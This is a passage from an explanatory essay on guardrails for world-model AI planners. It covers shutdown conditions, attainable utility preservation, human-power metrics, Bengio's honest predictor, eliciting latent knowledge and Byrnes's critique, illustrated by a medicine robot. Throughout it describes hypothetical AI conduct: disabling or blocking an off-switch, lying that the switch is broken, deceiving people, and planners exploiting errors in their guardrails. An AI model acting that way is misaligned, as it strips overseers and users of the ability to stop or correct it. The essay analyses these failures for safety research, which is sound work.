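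The definition also permits some manipulation that most people would object to. In one of the paper's examples, a system cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the result is good overall, a vigilant person has no reason to request shutdown, so the system meets all three conditions while its influence grows.

Even a definition of obedience, which doesn't include $U$, has to specify what counts as shutdown. Cutting the power may be enough for a household robot, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has passed its work to other agents.

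### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the idea that an action with a large side effect usually changes how well an agent could pursue many unrelated goals. Breaking a factory machine, for instance, affects every goal that the machine could have served. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and penalises changes in its ability to pursue them:

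$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The agent maximises its task reward minus the penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scale factor and multiplying it by a weight $\lambda$.

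The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble anything people value. Turner and colleagues drew 30 of them at random, and in one test as few as five were enough. They used five small grid worlds where an agent could push a crate into a corner permanently, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet that had nothing to do with its task. An ordinary agent achieved the best outcome in two of the worlds, and the full version of the method did so in all five.

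The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses in the off-switch test, the agent disabled the switch.

A simpler version of the method, which learned without a world model, also disabled the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent can escape shutdown if it disables the switch within two steps. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, when it should be about 250. The full version avoids this by using a model to compare the action with several steps of doing nothing. An effect that appears only after the comparison ends could still go unpenalized.

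Heitzig and Potham object that the method measures the agent's options rather than people's. For the medicine robot, this makes the penalty depend on what the model predicts the woman will do. If it predicts that she will switch the robot off tonight, blocking the switch greatly changes the robot's prospects. If it predicts that she will leave the robot on, blocking the switch barely changes those prospects, even though she can no longer stop the robot.

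*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by replacing the $Q_i$ with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the weight $\lambda$ while the system runs, which gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations. These guarantees can only be as relevant as the scoring functions, which someone still has to choose.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure people's options directly. For each goal $g$ that a person $h$ might have, the robot estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that she would reach it from state $s$ if she wanted to. The estimate takes into account what she knows and how often she makes mistakes. Her power, in bits, is

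$$W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s), \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^2.$$

If she can reach either of two goals for certain, $X_h = 2$ and she has 1 bit of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, she can reach each outcome with a probability of 0.5 by choosing the right toss. Then $X_h = 4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, so her power is 0.

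When there are several people, the robot tries to keep the sum of $1/X_h$ over all of them low, now and in the future. This sum gives the most weight to the people with the fewest options. The robot chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, in case the measure has left out something important.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated person and part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because this let the person reach more squares.

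In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a closely related measure from axioms and work out what a robot guided by it would do. For example, if a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot would ask for confirmation once before obeying. Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the measure as a constraint that prevents long-term human power from falling below its starting level, but they warn that there may be no available plan that satisfies it.

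The measure goes wrong, or at least gives an uncomfortable result, when the robot is very useful. Suppose the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and a person has $X_h = 100$ with its help. In the 2025 calculation, if she is likely to press each button about once in a hundred steps, the robot never leaves the destroy button enabled, because losing its help for good would take away too many of her options. If she would press the destroy button only once in a thousand steps, the robot enables it only when her $X_h$ without help would be at least 92. The robot usually leaves the pause button enabled, but disables that too if she could do almost nothing alone, as may be true of an elderly woman who depends on her robot.

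The measure can also reward deception. In another of their examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects, and the sum of $1/X_h$ is $9 + 1 = 10$. But a person who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. If a robot convinces each person that the other will defect, both cooperate, and the sum falls to about 3.6. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the robot has deceived both people.

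Heitzig and Potham reply that these things happen only when they increase human power overall, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. They also suggest penalising the gap between what people expect of one another and what the robot predicts, which would discourage this kind of lie. To reduce people's dependence on the robot, designers could make it assume that it might fail at any time. No one has tested any of this with real people, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach, which might fail if, for instance, the world model learned a conveniently flattering picture of human behaviour.

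### One switch under three measures

The medicine robot can leave its wall switch clear, park in front of it, or tell the woman the switch is broken. Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of squeezing past if the robot parks there. If the robot says the switch is broken, she believes it and doesn't try the switch.

For attainable utility preservation, the only auxiliary goal is to stay on for the next 60 minutes, with an undiscounted reward of 1 per minute. The table gives the penalty for an evening when she is about to switch the robot off and for a quiet evening when the model predicts she will leave it on. For the power measure, her possible goals are to have the robot on or to have it off.

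| Robot's action | Chance that it stops if she reaches for the switch | She reaches when she should | Penalty, she wants it off | Penalty, quiet evening | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch clear | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parks in front of it | 0.1 | Yes | 54 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Says that it is broken | 1 | No | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Obedience detects only the parking and vigilance detects only the lie, so Carey and Everitt require both. Attainable utility preservation detects the parking and the lie, but only when the person is about to use the switch. The power measure detects both even when she isn't, because it is based on what would happen if she wanted the robot off, whether or not she does.

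That last result depends on how the robot models the woman. If she were modelled as knowing that the switch works, the robot would predict that she could still turn it off, and her measured power would be a full bit despite the lie. Measuring her power therefore requires the same information about her beliefs as applying the definition of deception. Heitzig and Potham take a model of human behaviour as given and do not cover how to train it.

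### Which options, and whose

Measures based on options require fewer judgements about what is good than the harm formulas do. The woman's nurse and daughter disagree about how bad it is for her to miss a tablet, but they could agree that she has more options when she can reach the switch. The designers still have to define what counts as an option, and whether the guardrail works can depend on that definition.

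Suppose the woman can also choose among 100 television channels. If the designers list 101 goals, one for each channel and one for turning the robot off, losing the switch reduces her power from $\log_2 101$ to $\log_2 100$, or by 0.014 bits. Two extra channels would more than make up for it. If they instead list every combination of a channel with the robot on or off, losing the switch reduces the number of goals she can reach from 200 to 100, which is a loss of one bit, even though her situation is the same.

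The formula counts all goals equally, so designers do not have to rank them, but they must still judge how to divide the world into goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from the representations that large models learn. In a JEPA, that would mean finding the regions of the latent space that correspond to "the robot is off" or "the television shows the news", which raises the grounding problem again. Attainable utility preservation does not require designers to name goals when random ones work, as they did in grids with a few dozen squares. For more realistic settings, Turner and colleagues expect designers to use a few task-relevant auxiliary goals, such as handling vases, which designers would again have to choose.

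Designers also have to decide whose control matters. Carey and Everitt define their conditions for one person, so a machine can meet them for that person but not for someone else. They accept that designers may have to restrict a user's control to block harmful requests, and suggest that a democratic process might be a better authority than any individual.

Heitzig and Potham count everyone equally. In their basic version, no gain to just one other person can justify taking away the woman's last choice between two options if that person had two options to begin with, but gains to two other people can. If she, her daughter and her nurse have two options each, the sum of $1/X_h$, which the robot tries to keep low, is 1.5. Taking away her choice raises her own term from 0.5 to 1, but the sum still falls if the other two end up with more than four options each. The designers choose how strongly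 the robot is averse to inequality, and a stronger aversion raises the number of people who must gain. They must also decide whom to count, which Heitzig and Potham expect to become difficult when a system affects very large numbers of people.

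## The view that a truthful predictor should judge harm in ordinary words

Anyone who uses a formula for harm, deception or control must still choose a measure of welfare, a default action or a list of goals. Yoshua Bengio thinks designers should not use a formula. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in April 2026, he said that formalising harm is essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. He proposes training a neural network, called the predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. A guardrail would use the predictor to estimate how likely a plan is to cause a harm described in words, and reject the plan if that probability is above a threshold that society chooses.

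The designers of the medicine robot could type in "the woman swallows more medicine than her doctor prescribed", "the robot misleads her about her treatment" and "she can no longer switch the robot off". They would not write any code to detect these things.

### Training a predictor to explain what people say

Developers train ordinary language models to predict what a person would write next, so the models can repeat people's mistakes and lies. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing both the data and the aim of training. Many of them work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. LawZero calls the design Scientist AI, and its researchers published an account of it in 2025.

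Before training, a program rewrites each ordinary sentence as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. For example, the false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. The program states something as a plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, a proven statement or the output of a computation.

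The predictor then learns by explaining these records. Its explanations are also sentences, and when a record contains a claim, the predictor must consider the claim itself as a possible explanation. A flat Earth would explain why the society says the Earth is flat, but it conflicts with the rest of the data about the planet, so a shared false belief is the better explanation. A user can then ask the trained predictor how probable it is that the Earth is flat, as well as how probable it is that somebody would say so.

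The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, $D_n$ is the rewritten data and $P_0$ is a prior that favours short explanations. Bengio and his co-authors call a predictor honest if it approximates this probability regardless of what its answer will bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

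Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio compares the result to a climate model, which gives the same forecast however foolishly people react to it. A system rewarded for accurate predictions about the future could do better by making the future easier to predict, in Bengio's extreme example by killing everyone.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Even an exact posterior can underestimate a danger, because it averages over many theories of the world and the correct one may have little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out a more cautious rule, which is to act on the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, the true probability of harm can't exceed that estimate.

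To define "plausible", let $P(i)$ be the prior probability of theory $i$, $P(i \mid Z)$ its probability after observations $Z$, and $i^*$ the correct theory.

1. If the observations really come from $i^*$, the quantity $1/P(i^* \mid Z)$ does not grow on average as more of them arrive. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the probability of the correct theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$.
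2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it, and call the resulting set $I^\alpha$. The combined probability is at most 1, so the correct theory stays in the set if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$.
3. The true probability of harm is then no higher than the highest estimate in the set:

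$$P(H=1 \mid Z, i^*, x) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H=1 \mid Z, i, x).$$

Here $H=1$ means harm occurs, and $x$ is the situation together with the proposed action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds at all times and for every action.

Suppose the robot is about to give the woman her evening tablet, and the guardrail rejects any action with a harm estimate above 0.1.

| Theory | Probability | Harm if the robot gives the tablet | Kept at α = 0.1 | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
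|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has not had tonight's tablet | 0.90 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She took it while the robot was charging | 0.08 | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| She has started another drug that reacts badly with it | 0.02 | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |

A guardrail that used the average over the three theories, about 0.05, would allow the tablet. The cautious guardrail allows the tablet at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the estimate is 0.01, but rejects it at $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, where the estimates are 0.3 and 0.9.

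The guarantee depends heavily on the correct theory's prior probability. If that was 0.2, setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 gives a guarantee of just under 95 per cent. If the correct theory started as one of a million equally likely theories, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005 to give the same guarantee. With $\alpha$ that small, the set will probably contain a theory on which the tablet is dangerous. If the correct theory's prior probability was zero, there is no guarantee.

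Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. An agent could pull up to 25 times and learned about the levers from their payouts. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, and with $\alpha$ near 1 the machine often exploded. In between, the rule did about as well as using the average. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 per cent risk per pull. If every pull carries that much risk, 25 pulls cause an explosion about 93 per cent of the time. The medicine robot's designers would therefore need a limit for the whole evening as well as for each action.

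In this test, harm was a payout above a fixed number. The 2024 paper lists harm described in ordinary language as an open problem, along with how to compute the posterior efficiently and how to correct for a predictor's errors.

### LawZero's argument about training

A real predictor is a neural network that only approximates the posterior. It might underestimate harm because of ordinary errors, or because training had given it hidden goals. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses hidden goals. Its guardrail compares the estimated probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it does not:

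$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{act}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{do not act}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

$Q$ is the predictor's estimate. The guardrail blocks the action if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. Raising the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.7, and so does raising it from 33 to 50 per cent, so the rule treats the two increases alike.

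The rule also assumes that not acting is the cautious choice. The paper acknowledges that cases where inaction is risky need separate analysis. Withholding the woman's tablet is one such case, so her robot's designers still have to choose a default action.

The paper calls a predictor dangerous if a system using its guardrail would raise the risk of harm by more than a set amount. The probability that training produces such a predictor is at most

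$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks with about the same training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and to do so it must get 100 dangerous messages to each user past the guardrail. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors would make all 10,000 errors. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm.

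The number is meant as an illustration. It is so small because it assumes independence, which the theorem does not. A network that treated whatever users said about their own mood as true could pass all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. The mistake requires no hidden goal, and training might favour it if users usually tell the truth.

Nobody can compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ directly. Experiments could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large, but experiments alone could not certify that it is small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. That case does not cover human misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

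According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. Adapting an existing language model would be cheaper than training a predictor from scratch, but Bengio says the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. LawZero researchers also found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had masked their internal activations or added noise to them, often with perfect accuracy. This is a further reason for care, because some developers use masking during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained.

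### The case for ordinary words

People learn the word "harm" from examples of its use, and few could define it. The predictor would learn it as it learns every other word, by explaining what nurses, judges, novelists and patients write. Developers would not have to write a harm function, or label recordings of robots as they do to train failure classifiers. Text also covers far more kinds of harm than a laboratory could stage.

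Leaving the definition of harm vague can also make the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a harmful system that takes actions that "meaningfully reduce humans' ability to inspect, retrain, or shut it down". A formula would need a number in place of "meaningfully", and a planner could choose actions that fall just below that number. The predictor can instead spread its probability over several interpretations of the sentence. If telling the woman that her switch is broken counts as harm under interpretations with a combined probability of 0.7, the estimated probability of harm is 0.7, far above any sensible threshold.

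This works less well when people disagree about values. Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" as a preference that is neither true nor false, and their accuracy guarantees cover only claims that are one or the other. The disagreement between the woman's nurse and daughter over whether a missed tablet harms her may be partly about values. The designers could instead ask a factual question, such as whether the nurse would call it harm, but they would then be choosing whose judgement counts, which begins to resemble value learning.

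The sentence describing harm also has to cover the right harms. Bengio and colleagues concede that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem. They reply that the specification need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and not how the predictor learns. That is a good reason to think a badly worded sentence won't corrupt the predictor, but the guardrail will still pass a plan whose harm the sentence leaves out.

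### The diamond in the vault

An honest guardrail must report what the model represents about the world, even when people would believe something else. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of training a model to do this. They start with a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted future seems good, a setup that resembles LeCun's design.

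The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. One plan keeps the diamond in the vault, while another lets a thief take it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The model may represent the difference internally, because under the second plan it predicts that the camera will still show a diamond because of the photograph.

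Engineers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would supply the training answers after watching the videos. The reporter might become a direct translator, which reports what the model represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say.

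| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data include the photograph, the direct translator loses points for a correct answer and the human simulator does not. If the designers leave such cases out, both reporters fit the data equally well, and training could produce either. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about chatbots: training on human answers doesn't favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

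One remedy discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes, since a human simulator might ignore most of that state. But suppose a person watching the video would think there is a 1 per cent chance that the diamond is fake. A human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "fake" 1 per cent of the time. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing any of the information the state holds about the diamond.

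### Bengio's answer and its limits

Bengio's design avoids the mistake in the last row of the table. If a guard watches the video and says the diamond is safe, the data record only that the guard said so. Either a real diamond or a photograph of one would explain the statement. If police report that the diamond turned up in a pawnshop, the photograph becomes the better explanation.

In the interview, Bengio added that ARC's problem assumes a network's internal variables are "anonymous", so nobody knows where to look for a belief. His predictor's hypotheses are sentences, and training penalises answers that conflict with one another. The predictor can't easily treat "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning "the camera shows a diamond" if it must also explain the pawnshop.

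Some evidence suggests that predicting text leads networks to represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which each training example contains two statements by the same speaker, who tends to be truthful or untruthful in both. A network that recognises the first statement as false can predict the second better. Networks trained on this data learned to separate true from false internally, as large language models do. But this works because some speakers are more reliable than others, and if the photograph fools everybody, there is no reliable speaker to learn from.

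The cautious rule from 2024 is another partial answer. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when somebody records harm. Both predict the same data while the records are correct, so the data can't favour either. Suppose that, for the photograph plan, the first theory gives a 95 per cent chance of theft and the second a 1 per cent chance of a recorded theft. A guardrail that keeps both theories uses the higher figure and rejects the plan. This protection may end after the first successful tampering, because the false records then favour the wrong theory.

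The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm instead of the probability under the most alarming plausible theory. If the two theories have equal weight, the overall probability is 48 per cent. If the correct theory has a weight of only 2 per cent, the overall probability is about 3 per cent, which might pass the guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved ARC's problem, since a network could encode beliefs that never appear in its sentences. They argue that a hidden goal would still require coordinated errors, which training penalises. But a human simulator can make coordinated errors without any goal, because it answers every question as a well-informed person would. Friedl and colleagues (2026), who formalise the problem, consider honesty especially difficult for questions about things hidden from the person asking.

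The proposal is therefore most convincing for harms that people eventually discover. Inquiries, court cases and memoirs describe many lies about medicine that were later exposed, and these accounts help the predictor learn to distinguish the truth from what the victim believed. The text contains no such evidence about a way of fooling a camera that nobody has ever detected.

According to Wiblin, the interviewer, critics also doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and they worry that it will arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. This seems wise, because a check that doesn't depend on the predictor might catch a plan that the predictor misjudges.

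### A world model with no words

A JEPA trained on video contains no sentences, so its latent variables are the anonymous kind that Bengio contrasts with those in his own design. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A guardrail that judges harm in ordinary words would still need such a map to evaluate a JEPA's predictions.

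The robot's speech is the easiest part to judge, because it is already text. If the robot is about to tell the woman that her doctor has doubled her dose, the predictor can compare those words with the prescription without reading any latent state. This would be useful because speech is probably the robot's easiest way to deceive her.

Physical plans are harder to judge in ordinary words because the planner works with motor commands and latent states. One option is to train the predictor on video as well as text. Bengio's scheme accepts direct measurements as facts, so the data could include the image a camera recorded at 9:02. He also says the predictor could learn from records of what agents did and what followed. "She swallowed two tablets" would then be one hypothesis to explain the images, the prescription and what she said the next morning.

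With this option, the predictor itself would judge a plan's consequences instead of relying on the JEPA's predictions. It could be too slow to score every candidate. A planner like JEPA-Shield's, which replans five times a second and samples 3,840 candidates each time, would need 19,200 answers a second to score them all, but only five to check just the chosen plans.

The other option is to keep the JEPA's predictions and train a translator to describe them in words. People can't watch a future that exists only as latent states, so the translator would have to learn from their descriptions of real videos and then work on predicted states too. This translator is a reporter in ARC's sense. It would probably learn to count tablets, because the people describing the videos can count them. But if the robot crushed a tablet into the woman's tea with its back to the camera, they would write that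 it made tea, and the translator might learn to give the same description. The truthful predictor would then estimate the risk from the tea without accounting for the tablet.

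## The view that no known cost would hold against a planner

A guardrail that overlooks a tablet crushed into tea does little damage if the robot rarely considers that plan. But a planner searches for the lowest-cost plan, so it tends to find the harmful plans that its guardrail wrongly scores as harmless. Steven Byrnes built much of his 2023 critique of LeCun's position paper on this point. He argues that LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost would almost certainly produce an AI that wants to kill people, and that nobody has a better proposal that gives strong reason to expect otherwise.

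The claim about better proposals concerns evidence and leaves open whether a good cost is possible. Byrnes thinks one probably exists, because something in the human brain makes people kind at least some of the time. He calls this argument decent but not airtight. He also finds LeCun's list easy to improve on, and has ideas of his own that he thinks might work.

### A frozen network that scores kindness

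LeCun's paper describes the empathy terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in an implementation. A robot films its surroundings while moving at random. Paid workers rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain. Each frame's score is a weighted average of these ratings, with pain counting against it. Engineers train a network to predict the score, freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes calls this network the Prosociality Score Model. The method is much like the one for training a failure classifier, but it uses ratings of people's feelings instead of labels for spills.

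Byrnes first objects to what the ratings measure. An AI could strap people into beds and keep them on heroin until they thanked it for the next dose. The network might then score the outcome highest on company, joy and praise, and zero on pain. Byrnes offers this as one of countless possible errors, not as a forecast. A commenter suggested predicting how people today would judge the outcome if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. That is a better question for the raters, and Byrnes agreed that LeCun's wording about joy could be improved. But a network trained on better ratings would still have to generalise from them.

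The empathy term would also have to compete with others on LeCun's list. A cost for low battery gives a robot a reason to stop people from leaving it uncharged, and a cost for boredom gives it a reason to stop them from keeping it somewhere dull. Designers could remove these terms, but Byrnes thinks the system may need curiosity to learn. Even without them, ordinary tasks create similar incentives, as in Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot.

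### New situations and new plans

The frozen network learned from ordinary scenes but must score everything the AI encounters later. In Byrnes's example, an AI discovers that films of happy people lower its cost, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds that certain textures lower the cost much further. The textures mean nothing to a person, but the network did not learn to ignore them in training. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

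A separate problem is that the critic learned from past states but has to judge plans that nobody has tried. An AI able to invent technology could consider plans unlike anything in its history. If the critic wrongly predicts a low cost for one of them, the planner will prefer that plan, because it has no way to distinguish a plan that exploits the critic's error from a good plan.

The medicine robot could fail in either way. The frozen network might misclassify a sedated smile as joy. The critic might predict a pleasant evening from a plan to order sedatives online, because no such plan had led to a bad result before. Correcting the network would not correct the critic, which has learned only from the robot's past evenings. Byrnes mentions that engineers could deal with both problems at once if they could read the trained critic well enough to check directly whether its judgements match what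 they intended.

### What search does to a small error

An audit measures how often a guardrail is wrong about plans that an inspector has collected, but a planner picks its own plans. For example, a guardrail might miss one in a thousand unsafe plans, with independent errors. If every unsafe plan would finish the task sooner than any safe one, the planner will use an unsafe plan whenever at least one gets through.

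| Unsafe plans the planner considers | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,840 | 98% |

The last row uses the number of candidates that JEPA-Shield's planner samples for each decision. At that number, a guardrail that catches 99.9 per cent of unsafe plans in an audit would fail in almost every search. A planner that follows the gradient of the cost may need far fewer attempts, because the gradient leads towards a lower cost even where the cost is wrong.

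In practice, a guardrail's errors are correlated. Similar plans tend to get similar scores, so the guardrail may catch a thousand variations on an overdose, or miss all of them. The planner also favors a misjudged plan only if that plan does better on the task or on some other cost.

A guardrail used as a constraint is safer than the cost term Byrnes criticizes. His AI lowers its cost by raising the kindness score as far as it can, so it favors plans whose kindness is overestimated. Under a constraint, the planner gains nothing by raising the score of a plan that already counts as safe. A robot with such a constraint would have no reason to make films with strange textures, but it would still sedate the woman if that got her to bed sooner and the network scored the result as safe.

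*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) gives a simple example of a fixed cost misleading a planner. A ball must go through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. The cost is the usual latent distance to a picture of the goal. A ball just across the wall from the goal looks much like a ball at the goal, so it gets a low cost and the planner leaves it in the wrong room. The planner succeeded in only four of the 23 test cases where the wall blocked the direct path.

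They then trained a small adapter that changes only how the cost compares latent states. It learned mainly to usually give later moments of a successful run a lower cost than earlier ones. With the encoder, world model and planner unchanged, successes in the 23 blocked cases rose from four to 22. The success rate rose from 54 to 98 per cent over all 50 cases, and from 82 to 96 per cent in a maze.

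This was a task cost, not a guardrail, but the fault was clearly in the cost, because it also appeared when Mylonas and Spyropoulos scored real pictures instead of predictions. The repair supports LeCun's view that engineers can fix an objective after it fails. Designers could do something similar for a guardrail before release by running the planner against it in simulation and asking people to inspect the plans that get through. But the adapter needed 6,121 attempts in the two-room test alone, and the researchers could always tell whether the ball had arrived. If the harmful plans that get through a guardrail also look harmless to the inspectors, the designers will have no identified failures to train on.

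### A fixed cost on a changing representation

A commenter on Byrnes's critique pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives latent states, not raw images. Byrnes replied that this might make the frozen network generalise somewhat better, but would make labelling harder. A latent state may represent how the system interprets a scene as well as what is in it. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, a state that represents the comfort should presumably get a low cost, and one that represents the distress should get a high cost. People can't interpret the numbers that make up a latent state, so they don't know which of the two they are labelling.

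This objection is weaker against existing safety filters, because people label pictures for them. It matters more when the state summarises a long history, or when the world model has predicted a state that has no picture.

Byrnes also asked how an immutable cost could work when the world model keeps learning. For example, suppose a robot's latent state has two coordinates, the dose and the distance from the wall switch, and a frozen guardrail forbids a first coordinate above 1. The guardrail blocks the state (2, 0), which represents a double dose. If further training swaps the coordinates, the same double dose becomes (0, 2) and the guardrail permits it. The world model may still predict as well as before, in which case its training error would not reveal the problem.

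Engineers could stop the encoder from learning, but then the robot couldn't form new concepts from what it sees. Or they could keep the labelled pictures, run them through the new encoder and train the cost again. Retraining solves the problem of swapped coordinates, but then only the labels are immutable, not the cost. The labels can also become outdated. If people marked every picture of the robot making tea as safe, those labels are misleading after the robot learns that tea can hide a tablet.

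### Slower learning and extra modules

Roman Leventov replied in the same comment thread that the difference between a fixed module and a trainable one is a matter of degree. A cost that engineers revise between versions is learning very slowly. They could also slow the world model's learning so that the cost, the monitoring tools and people's understanding of the system keep up. He suggested that the model's high-level concepts might have to stay almost the same over any five-year period.

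This would largely prevent the mismatch between the cost and the representation, and it fits LeCun's expectation that engineers will revise objectives as problems appear. But it would be expensive, since a competitor's system could learn new concepts every month. It also wouldn't slow the search, so within a single version the planner could still test thousands of plans a second against any errors in the cost.

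Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes additional modules. The Altruism Controller would record how much social costs and self-interested costs usually contribute to plans in each context. If self-interested costs contributed unusually heavily to a plan, the controller would make the system plan again. Other modules, inside the critic, would check whether plans meet human standards in ethics, epistemology, psychology and other disciplines. Leventov admits that the controller could fail and that the robot could tamper with it. He also admits that people disagree about these disciplines, and he isn't sure a network could learn them from examples.

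The controller might catch a robot that blocks its switch to protect its battery. It would miss the failure that worries Byrnes most, because a plan that exploits errors in the kindness network gets a high social score and so looks unusually altruistic.

The additional critic modules seem more useful, if they make different mistakes. Two independent checks that each miss one unsafe plan in a thousand would together miss one in a million. But networks trained on ratings from the same people would probably share many errors, which would make the improvement much smaller. Byrnes replied to Leventov that he had no idea what code to write for such modules, even if only one person's opinion counted.

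### Byrnes's later work

Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, still holds that nobody knows the right objective for such systems. He argues that a penalty for lying amounts to a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when something detects the lie. LeCun's planner is a little different, since its cost applies to predicted states and could in principle rise before anyone is fooled. But a cost learned from labels may still miss the kinds of lies that fooled the labellers.

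Byrnes again calls LeCun's account of the intrinsic cost cursory and flawed, but he credits LeCun with having a proposal at all. In the companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a suitable reward function exists. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he warns that algorithms that choose actions by reinforcement learning and search would tend to produce ruthless AI. He excludes today's large language models because he thinks they still get most of their abilities by imitating people. His argument therefore applies much more directly to LeCun's design than to the chatbots LeCun criticises.

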